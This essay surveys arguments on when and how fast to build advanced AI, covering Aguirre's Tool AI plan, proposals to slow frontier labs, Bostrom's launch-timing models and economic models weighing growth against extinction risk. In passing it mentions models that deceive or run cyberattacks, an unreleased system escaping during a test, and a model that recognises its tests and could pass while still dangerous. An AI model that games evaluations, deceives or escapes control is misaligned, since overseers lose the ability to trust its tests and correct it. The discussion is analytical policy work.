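The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, tries to reduce that loss. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the most capable people. A system with only one of these, such as a program that excels at Go but does nothing else, is fairly easy to control. Systems with two are more useful and riskier. Aguirre would forbid only systems that combine all three, and calls the rest "Tool AI".

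Aguirre's plan has four parts. Governments would track the computing power that companies use for AI and set hard caps on it, partly through security features built into the chips. Developers of systems that combine all three properties would face strict liability, meaning they would pay for any harm even if they had been careful, while makers of more limited systems would get legal protection. Regulators would also require stronger safety guarantees for more dangerous systems. To provide a guarantee, developers would have to estimate the probability of failure and justify the estimate, as engineers already do for aircraft.

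*Engineering the future*, a later chapter of the essay *Keep The Future Human*, argues that people would lose surprisingly little by holding off on AGI. Biologists don't need an artificial biologist if they have good enough tools, and some of the most impressive scientific AI is already narrow. Aguirre admits that cures for all diseases would take longer and that this is a real drawback. But he argues that almost everyone will still get the benefits if people wait until they can build AGI safely, whereas everyone may lose everything if they rush.

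The phrase "almost everyone" excludes a large group. At present death rates, about 600 million people would die during a ten-year delay, though Tool AI would prevent some of those deaths and AGI would not have prevented them all. The asymmetry still holds for the young and for future generations, who could gain from waiting and would have the most to lose from a disaster.

Another reply is that AI tools won't stay distinct from AGI. A program that suggests a medical experiment becomes more valuable if it can also order the chemicals and run the experiment, so customers will pay developers to add autonomy. Mechanize makes this argument about AI that replaces workers. The same argument gives Aguirre a reason to want legal caps, since the market alone won't limit AI to tools. However, he considers tools probably manageable as long as they stay comparable to the most advanced systems of early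 2025, when he was writing. Models have improved so much since then that a cap at that level would require people to give up systems they already use.

### A century of change in a decade

Even well-aligned AI could cause trouble by changing the world faster than people can respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* by comparing growth rates. Humanity's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that developers increase the computing used to train leading models by a factor of about 4.5 each year, and that better algorithms make the same computing go about three times as far. Improvements after training add another factor of about three, so the total grows more than 30-fold a year. Once AI does a large share of the world's research, research as a whole would therefore grow much faster, and they expect a century of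 technological progress in less than ten years.

To convey what that would be like, they imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

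The danger of faster change is that people's thinking and institutions wouldn't keep up. If everything sped up equally, history would run faster and end in the same place. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They expect AI advisers to help, but some decisions will come before those advisers are good enough. Countries may also be willing to agree to share power only while none of them knows who will come out ahead.

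James Pethokoukis, who writes the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, doubts that change will come so quickly. His *AI anxiety* points out that factories took decades to reorganise around electricity and that fewer than one in five American businesses were using AI. Even if AI makes programming almost free, the economy will still have to wait for power lines and regulators. The pace of AI research is also in doubt. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that AI progress has sped up but that each further step costs more than the last.

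Bottlenecks like these would give institutions more time, but they would also make patients wait longer. An optimist can't use them to dismiss the danger and then promise a century of medical progress in a decade. They may also delay benefits more than some harms, because a new drug has to pass clinical trials, while a cyberattack needs no approval.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that faster progress would be worse than slower. They mainly want people to prepare now, for example by designing institutions early and building AI tools that improve collective decisions. They mention that regulators' fixed schedules reportedly delayed COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, where officials had to give 15 days' notice of a key meeting. An optimist would want the officials to move faster, but not every institution can. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions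 to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If political institutions can't become much faster, the remaining way to help them keep up is to slow AI.

### Optimists who want to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that begins with the hope of a dramatically better future. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it, and the number of signatories soon passed 1,200. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI research. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, as Mowshowitz emphasises in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

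The signatories want these tools because each company would lose out by slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that races alone gets 4, and its cautious rival gets 0. Whatever the other does, each does better by racing, so both race and end up with 1. Now suppose both companies decide that racing is so dangerous that doing it alone is worth only 2. Each would then prefer to slow down if it were sure the other would too. Inspections that provide this assurance can be enough in the second case, but in the first a company would still gain by cheating, so an agreement would also need penalties.

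A guest essay on Noahpinion replies that the statement assumes three things: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be seriously risky, and that being able to slow it down is a good response. It also warns that governments shouldn't treat slowing progress lightly. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, suspects that many opponents of the statement picture "fast" AI as quick by historical standards but far slower than what the signatories fear. If so, much of the disagreement is about forecasts, and some opponents might accept a slowdown if progress turned out to be as fast as the signatories expect.

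In *AI 2040*, a scenario from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario, also called Plan A, but does not predict it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that several companies in several countries would advance slowly under a "verified slowdown", which would give people more time to prevent loss of control, concentrated power and mass unemployment. Rodriguez and Cox note that economic growth in the scenario still roughly doubles every year and that only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s.

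One reader of Astral Codex Ten, a newsletter that presented the plan, objected that it would delay AI's benefits for no good reason and weaken the best answer to falling birth rates and productivity. Another wanted more thought about what would happen if AI's self-improvement stalled. Progress might then have been safely slow without a treaty, and people would have built international controls against a danger that never came. But if self-improvement took off before the controls existed, there would be no time to build them. This is a reason to prepare them early and tighten them only if the evidence justifies it.

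Amodei wants to start sooner and on a smaller scale. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers had nothing useful to do with the time. Studying the dangers of those early models was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. He believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a similar point in its list of reasons against slowing AI, that safety work may go best just before the dangerous systems arrive. Optimists who opposed a pause in 2023 for that reason now have to consider whether that time has arrived.

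Amodei's plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, much as supervisors work inside some banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law prevents such agreements. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Elon Musk endorsed the idea but expected research to continue, with companies holding back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Holding back releases would do little to address Amodei's main worry, since a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

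The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* raises two problems with the plan. First, inspectors can't easily measure the pace of self-improvement. Satellites could count the missiles that Cold War treaties limited, but a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators would partly solve this for companies that let them in, but China would remain a problem. Second, Amodei wants America to slow down while using chip controls to widen its lead. The newspaper describes a model of a two-player AI race in which the trailing player stops racing when it comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's *Global Times* has already called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Donald Trump's answer was that "whoever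 wins AI wins".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to set the pace. Anthropic was ahead and preparing to sell shares when he proposed slowing everyone down. A leading company's stake in a slowdown doesn't make the slowdown a bad idea, but it is a good reason for governments to write the rules and for people outside the industry to check them.

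Accelerationists can support pacing because it might get us advanced AI sooner. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a military saying about how hurrying causes mistakes that waste time. To see when this could be true, suppose that careful development takes *d* years longer, that a serious accident would lead governments to halt AI for *B* years, and that care lowers the chance of such an accident by *r*. AI then arrives sooner on average with careful development if *rB* is greater than *d*. If care takes one extra year and an accident would bring a ten-year halt, care has to lower the chance of an accident by more than 10 percentage points.

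An accelerationist who dislikes pacing could reply that it guarantees a delay to prevent an accident that might never happen, and that limits on development may stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. Nobody has good estimates of *r* or *B*, so the calculation can't settle whether to slow down. It does show that wanting advanced AI as soon as possible is compatible with slowing down for a year or two. It gives much less support to a delay of several decades, which would set AI back longer than almost any accident short of extinction.

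## When to build if only existing people count

For people alive today, a thirty-year delay is much worse than a two-year one because many of them would die during it. On a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist anyway, those deaths are the main drawback of waiting. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks which launch date would be best for people who exist now. He leaves out the vast number of possible future people, whom his earlier work stressed, and stranger considerations such as digital minds that matter morally. He doesn't claim that the person-affecting view is correct.

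### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom finds it misleading to compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, as several critics of AI have done. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day from causes other than AI. He instead compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. If she refuses a bypass operation, her risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and she can expect to live only several more months. The operation might kill her immediately, but if it works she will have many more years in better health. She might also ask whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available, and whether she is likely to live that long.

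### The break-even risk

In the simplest model, people either build superintelligence immediately or never build it. Without it, the average person alive has about 40 years left. If it goes well, Bostrom supposes that medicine will lower everyone's chance of dying to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. People who faced only that risk would live about 1,400 more years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *P* as the probability of catastrophe, building raises life expectancy when

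(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40.

This is true for any *P* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, so that people had 60 years left instead of 1,400, the break-even probability would be about 33%.

The general condition is

*P* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀).

Here *m*₀ and *q*₀ are the yearly death rate and the quality of a year of life before a successful launch, and *m*₁ and *q*₁ are the same quantities afterward. When the death rate is constant, average remaining life is 1 divided by that rate, so 40 years corresponds to 2.5% a year. The fraction is therefore the value of the life people already expect, divided by the value of the life they would have after success. If each year after success were twice as good, the 33% threshold would rise to 67%, and the 97% threshold to nearly 99%.

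A less extreme prediction still gives a high threshold. Amodei hopes for lifespans of about 150 years, which would leave a 30-year-old with 120 more years instead of roughly 40. The break-even risk for that 30-year-old would be 67%.

These averages don't show who gains. If only one person in ten received the life-extending treatments after a successful launch, the average remaining life would still be 176 years and the break-even risk would still be 77%. But nine people in ten would have accepted a large chance of death and gained nothing.

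### When to stop waiting

The first model ignores the option of building later, when safety research may have made a launch less dangerous. Bostrom's next model therefore lets the catastrophe probability fall over time, at a proportional rate *r*. Waiting one more year has three effects on the average person, and we can measure each as a share of the long life she hopes for:

1. The catastrophe probability falls by about *rP*, so her chance of getting the long life rises by that much if she survives the wait.
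2. She has a probability *m*₀ of dying during the year. If she does, she loses the (1 − *P*) chance she had of getting the long life.
3. She lives an extra year before the launch. One year is 1/1,400 of the long life, which is the same number as *m*₁.

Waiting is worthwhile as long as the first and third effects together outweigh the second:

*rP* > *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁.

People should keep waiting as long as the benefits of another year outweigh the chance of dying during it and so missing a successful launch. Those benefits are the year's fall in the probability of catastrophe and, to a small extent, the extra year of ordinary life.

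For example, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year. At first it is falling by 5 percentage points a year, while the right-hand side of the rule is only about 1.2 points, so waiting is clearly better. The two sides become equal when

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*) = 0.0243 / 0.125 ≈ 19%.

A 50% risk takes about 9.5 years to fall that far. Bostrom's appendix gives the same rule as a formula for the launch date:

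*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

where *p*₀ is the starting risk. With these numbers the formula also gives about 9.5 years. His own figure is 9.4 years because he takes 10% as the total fall over a year, which makes the continuous rate slightly higher, at about 10.5%. The launch risk is then just under 19%.

In this example, launching immediately, with a 50% risk of extinction, would give people an average of 700 more years, and waiting 9.5 years would give them about 900. Waiting 30 years would reduce the risk to 2.5%, but the average would be only about 670 years because more than half of them would have died before the launch. Someone who cares only about these people's life expectancy would therefore slightly prefer launching now to waiting 30 years.

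However, the model overstates the harm of delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5% a year, but the actual rate is less than 1% because most people are young or middle-aged and have a low risk of dying soon. The rate will rise as they age. If it were between 1% and 1.3% at launch, the same rule would give a wait of about 15 to 18 years, with a launch risk of roughly 8% to 11%. Correcting this one simplification can therefore add more than five years to the best delay.

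### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adjusts how much the extra years are worth, starting with discounting, which means caring less about a year of life simply because it is further away. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 40 years of remaining life are worth about 18 years now, and 1,400 are worth about 33. The long life is then less than twice as valuable as the ordinary one, instead of 35 times, and the break-even risk in the build-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%.

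A second adjustment makes each year after the transition twice as good as a year now, which favours an earlier launch. But even if life after the transition were infinitely good, launching immediately would be best only if the risk were below about 34%, assuming a 3% discount rate and safety work that cut the risk by 10% a year. Above that level, a short wait would improve people's chances of reaching that life. A large enough gain in quality can also make discounting favour an earlier launch rather than a later one, because impatient people want the better life to start soon.

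The third adjustment accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Bostrom represents this by making the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, after adjusting for discounting and quality. Doubling a life then makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin flip is a bad bet. Health economists estimated this kind of curve from choices about ordinary lengths of life, and nobody knows whether it holds for lives of several centuries.

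The figures below, from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, are the best waiting times for a starting risk of 50%. Each column also includes the adjustments from the columns to its left.

| Yearly fall in risk | Life-years only | With 3% discounting | Later life twice as good | With caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
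| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

If safety work is fast, the adjustments hardly matter, because a short wait removes most of the risk. If it is very slow, the best launch date ranges from now to 29 years away, depending on how people value the future. If it makes no progress at all, there is no reason to wait for it, so the choice is between launching now and never launching.

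Nobody has measured how fast safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe, and how long to wait also depends heavily on the starting risk. Under these four sets of assumptions, someone who puts that risk at 20%, within the range Amodei gave in 2023, and expects it to fall by 10% a year would wait between zero and 2.6 years. That is close to the one or two extra years Amodei wants. Someone who puts it at 50% would wait 7 to 11 years, about as long as the halt that Fithian and Holliday propose.

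### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

In the models so far, people can launch AGI whenever they like, but nobody has AGI yet. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before using it at scale.

He expects safety work to go fastest at the start of the second phase, when researchers could test the actual system instead of its weaker predecessors and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow later as they ran out of easy improvements. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year until then. Once AGI exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, by 25% over the following year, by 10% a year for the next five years, and by 2% a year after that.

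If the risk would be 50% today, it is about 30% when AGI arrives, 21% after the first 3.6 months, and 15% a year later. It is best to launch then, after a pause of about 1.3 years, because another year of safety work would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths and the delay. The best pause is 3.6 months if the starting risk is 20%, and three years if it is 80%.

Bostrom also considers what happens if people can speed up the first phase. With a starting risk of 20%, they would do best to get AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than they otherwise could have. Hurrying lets them reach the period of rapid safety progress sooner. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", though with a starting risk of 80%, they would do better not to hurry at all.

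This advice depends on the rates Bostrom assumes for safety progress, which he supports with plausible reasons but no measurements. It also depends on AGI being fairly safe before launch, since in the model AI can cause a catastrophe only when people deploy it. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, before anyone had decided to deploy the system. If an unreleased system can escape or copy itself, building it sooner is dangerous even if nobody deploys it, and a pause after it exists may come too late. Bostrom does consider a world where the death rate is twice the ordinary one once AGI is possible, which makes the best pause somewhat shorter, but this scenario doesn't include an accident that kills everyone during the pause.

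Someone who accepts the two-phase result still has to decide which phase we are in. If Amodei is right that researchers can already learn a lot from today's models, some of the rapid progress is available now and slowing down makes sense. If the crucial methods are still undiscovered, the same result is a reason to keep going and save the pause for later.

Bostrom warns that nobody controls when advanced AI is built, and that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for instance by moving the work to less careful countries. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to pause and use its lead for safety work, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

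### What safety tests add

People may not know how dangerous a system is when they get it. To represent this, Bostrom supposes that the initial catastrophe probability is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20%, developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk, so riskier systems fail more often.

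The seven possible risks average 50%. If developers ran a test before doing any safety work, a pass would lower that average to about 20% and a fail would raise it to about 80%. Developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a date in advance. Bostrom finds that this always raises the expected value of the outcome, although the gain in his model is small because the tests are crude and infrequent.

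The calculation assumes that a system's chance of passing a test depends only on how dangerous it is. A system that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass repeatedly while remaining dangerous, and OpenAI's Astra already recognises some of its tests. Testing also has no value if the people in charge intend to launch regardless of the results.

### Who would want an early launch

The best launch date for an individual can differ from the best date for the average person. In the worked example, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, someone with eight years left to live should want to launch at once. She would accept any risk up to about 55%, because she will probably die before it falls much further. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the low death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will give everyone. She loses almost no expected life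 by waiting until she begins to age, so she should prefer to wait for decades.

Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and are less able to wait. People in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

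This argument assumes that the poor would receive the benefits. Even Amodei is less confident of that than of the cures themselves. If the treatments went mainly to the rich, poor people would share the risk of extinction but get much less in return. Giving them priority could then favour a later launch.

It is also unclear who is worse off when people differ in age. An old person has fewer years left, but a young one has lived fewer so far. Bostrom rejects counting only the years already lived. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30, and a single dose of a drug that would let one of them live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old doesn't have a stronger claim to the drug just for being younger.

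Some people think that a life is complete at around seventy and that living longer adds little. Bostrom calls this view the "full cup". If it is right, the best launch date is much later, because the old have little to gain from superintelligence and the young could lose the normal lifespan they expect. He suspects people find the view plausible because old age now often brings illness and loneliness, which better medicine might remove. Even now, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over in one study would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

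### Other ways to live longer

The surgery comparison is most persuasive if the patient has no other treatment. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing, whether from ordinary research or more limited AI, could justify a much longer wait. In his example, people become confident that medicine will reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years. They might then prefer to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because they would lose no more life by waiting that long than they would now by waiting less than ten years.

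This matters for Aguirre's proposal to build AI tools while banning AGI. If the tools substantially extended people's lives, people would lose less by waiting for AGI. Bostrom models what would happen if death rates fell but doesn't estimate how likely that is, so his main results can't show that superintelligence is the only realistic hope for people alive today. Some of his readers also proposed preserving people's brains until medicine could revive them. He agreed that this would justify waiting longer, but noted that hardly anyone chooses it.

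### The assumed 1,400 years

The figure of 1,400 years is an assumption about what medicine will achieve, and no evidence shows that superintelligence would achieve it. Bostrom calls it conservative, since AI might also prevent accidents and suicides. He has said that he picked the number somewhat arbitrarily to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk, and that in some of his fuller models an immediate launch would not be best even if people lived a billion years. The arithmetic supports this last claim, because at a 3% discount rate even an endless life is worth only about 33 years now, hardly more than a life of 1,400 years.

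A smaller gain in remaining life changes the best wait much more. In the worked example, if people would have 120 years left after a successful launch, the best wait rises from 9.5 years to about 13. With only 60 years left, it rises to about 20, and the launch risk falls to about 7%. The case for hurrying therefore depends on AI greatly extending life, which is much less certain than AI curing some diseases.

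### Consent and what people value

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit, who worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that the calculation leaves out many things people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world to continue, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel out. He also thinks AI could help people understand the world. He conceded that the wish for the world to continue needs a separate analysis.

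In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström adds that this cancelling out considers only people alive today, so it leaves out future generations, whom he also cares about. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a thousand years of life. This is a guess, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill, but it illustrates how far the models are from being based on what people say they want. Häggström was 58 when he wrote this, so by the models' arithmetic he has reason to want an earlier launch than most people do, yet he calls accelerating AI under present conditions abhorrent.

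Häggström also objects that the paper doesn't mention consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. He thinks requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, which might be too much even for him, so he proposes informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom answered a similar point from Kulveit in the discussion thread for *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that one can analyse a patient's options without claiming the right to choose for her. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison treats eight billion people as one patient, and an operation that is worth the risk for the oldest of them may not be for the youngest.

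Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing an excuse. If anyone calls the conclusions reckless, Bostrom can answer that they follow only from one moral view, even though he chose to publish on that view first and leave the others for later. Bostrom accepts that people may quote him carelessly. He states in the paper that it doesn't by itself support any policy, but he also calls surgery the "appropriate analogy" without repeating that this holds only on a person-affecting view.

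### Future generations

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out everyone who might live later, which is its most important omission. One critic in the discussion of the paper argued that this choice practically settles the answer, and that by the same reasoning earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people equally. He wants to work out what each moral view implies before combining them, and has written several papers from the opposite view.

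Bostrom notes in his footnotes that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected share of people whom a launch would kill. The model therefore treats a 19% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 19% of people. For anyone who cares at all about humanity's future, the risk of everyone dying is much worse, because it might leave nobody to have children or carry on anything people value.

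Even a modest concern for later generations delays the best launch date. One reader suggested a case in which people would sacrifice a tenth of their own life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. In the worked example, they could then wait about 20 years instead of 9.5. Their life expectancy would fall from about 900 years to about 810, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to about 7%.

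## When to build if growth and future generations count

An impersonal view counts the value of possible future lives as well as the interests of people alive now. It can favour a far longer wait than a modest concern for later generations does, because on this view a catastrophe could mean losing thousands of generations instead of one. Economists have also modelled how much extinction risk growth can justify, whether growth itself makes people safer, and how slowly to go while people are still learning about the danger.

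### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003) begins *Astronomical Waste* by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The galaxies near ours contain about ten trillion stars. If advanced technology could support ten billion people around each of them, every second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. This seems to give anyone who wants as many good lives as possible an overwhelming reason to hurry.

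Bostrom concludes the opposite. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. He estimates that lowering this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

For example, suppose civilization will last a billion years if the transition goes well, each of those years is equally valuable, and the risk of catastrophe is 20%. Launching now gives an expected 800 million good years, while waiting ten years to reduce the risk to 19% gives about 810 million. Even a delay of roughly 12 million years would be worth that one-percentage-point reduction. In Bostrom's 2026 model, by contrast, existing people who faced the same 20% risk would wait less than three years,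 even if safety work cut the risk by a tenth every year.

(Many writers now use the phrase for what humanity would lose by never settling the galaxies, as the reference entry *astronomical waste* points out. Bostrom meant the cost of settling them late.)

This argument depends on valuing distant lives as much as near ones. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the billion years would be worth about as much as 100 undiscounted years. A ten-year delay would then lose nearly a tenth of the future's value. Leaving aside the value of ordinary life in the meantime, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk from 20% to below 12%. Utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting because it makes people matter less just for being born later.

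It is also an argument for safety, so it supports delay only when delay makes people safer. If a pause had a 2% chance of ending in a permanent ban or a devastating war, it would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than two percentage points to be worthwhile. On this view, wolajacy's fear that a pause could permanently prevent superintelligence would matter a great deal, even though it seems unlikely to come true.

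### If AI carried on without people

One reply is that Bostrom's reasoning is sound but doesn't apply to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave a planet with no civilization, but an AI that replaced humanity could settle the galaxies itself. If AI systems can have lives worth living, the future might keep most of its value. People alive today would then have the most at stake. Their deaths would still be terrible, but they also lose the most by waiting for cures. On this view, people who insist that the future must be human are favouring their own species, which a utilitarian shouldn't do.

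The reply needs several assumptions:

1. AI systems would be conscious, or would have lives that can go well or badly for some other reason.
2. The systems that took over would create good lives, even though their makers had failed to give them the aims they intended.
3. Their civilization would last about as long as a human one and spread about as far.
4. Human survival has no special value beyond the welfare of the people who live.

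The first three have to be almost exactly right. Let *s* be the value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a future in which humans survive. Reducing the risk by one percentage point gains 0.01 × (1 − *s*) of the value of the human future. If *s* is 90%, this reduction is still worth a delay of about a million years in the example above. A ten-year delay that reduced the risk by one point would lose more value than it gained only if *s* were above about 99.9999%.

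A defender can answer that nobody knows what *s* is. An AI civilization might be much worse than ours or much better, so its expected value could be equal to ours or higher. But we know that humans are conscious and we don't know that about AI, which lowers the expected value of an AI-run future unless something else makes up for it. A larger population alone probably doesn't. Bostrom's larger estimate, of 10³⁸ lives lost for every century of delay, already assumes that computers can run minds like ours, so people who rely on it have accepted that digital minds can live well. But a civilization still steered by humans could create those minds too.

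On an impersonal view, even uncertainty about *s* is a reason to wait, because a few decades of research into AI consciousness would be a negligible delay compared with a billion years. Someone already confident that *s* is above 1 would not have this reason to wait, but her view would be close to successionism.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

Bostrom (2003) treats the value of a good life as fixed and counts how many such lives there will be. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept to make lives richer and longer. A journal published the paper as *The AI Dilemma* (2024).

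His first model imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure to illustrate the choice. People decide how many years to run the AI, then stop and keep whatever standard of living they have reached. The rule is to keep going as long as

value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption < *g*/*δ*,

where *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly risk. Here *g*/*δ* is 10. Studies of how much people pay to avoid deadly risks suggest that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. People should therefore start the AI. As they get richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to what they consume, and they should stop when the ratio reaches 10.

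How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called *γ* (gamma). If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, however rich she already is. Consumption would then have to rise 55-fold before the ratio reached 10. That would take 40 years, and the total risk of extinction over that time would be about one in three.

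If *γ* is 2, wellbeing in Jones's model is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's American average is 1. Americans are already at 6, and more wealth could never take them past 7, so they should run the AI for only four and a half years, accepting a total risk of 4% to become 57% richer. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so they shouldn't start the AI even if *γ* is 1.

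People with different incomes would also accept different levels of risk. With *γ* at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times her consumption, so she would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for the same growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

In Jones's second model, people take the whole risk once, when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking. "Unlimited consumption" means a singularity in which AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once.

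| *γ* | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Unlimited consumption, same death rate | Unlimited consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Most economic research on the question uses values above 1, so Andreessen's case for growth looks weak if growth means only more consumption. Longer lives change the result because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of the 1% death rate, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate reduces the total to 1.5%, which makes the same level of wellbeing worth a third more. That gain justifies a 25% risk even if nobody gets richer.

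Jones also finds that caring more about the distant future can make people accept more risk. If he lowers the discount rate far enough, unlimited consumption and a halved death rate together justify a risk of about 91% when *γ* is 2 or 3. Without the fall in deaths, the acceptable risk drops to 3% or less. This is partly because fewer deaths permanently speed up population growth in this model. But in a simpler version with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan still justifies a risk of up to 50%.

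Jones reaches a different conclusion from *Astronomical Waste* because he compares a different pair of options. In his model, later generations get longer lives only if people take the gamble now. If people can wait until the gamble is safer, later generations get the long lives anyway and face less risk of never existing. Jones recognizes that it may be best to wait while safety work keeps lowering the risk, and to use his calculation only once the risk stops falling. *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, a post that extends his model to pauses, reports in a correction from August 2025 that some pause is best under certain assumptions.

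### Getting through the danger faster

Jones's second model includes no extinction risk for people who leave the AI alone, but they already live with nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this can reverse the usual trade-off between growth and safety. They distinguish state risk, the danger of spending time at a given level of technology, from transition risk, the danger of developing something new. Their case for speed rests on state risk:

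1. The chance of catastrophe each year depends on the level of technology.
2. If that chance never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will happen eventually, however fast people go.
3. If it does fall towards zero, people are passing through a dangerous period.
4. Faster progress means they spend fewer years in that period.
5. So faster progress either makes no difference to long-run survival or improves it.

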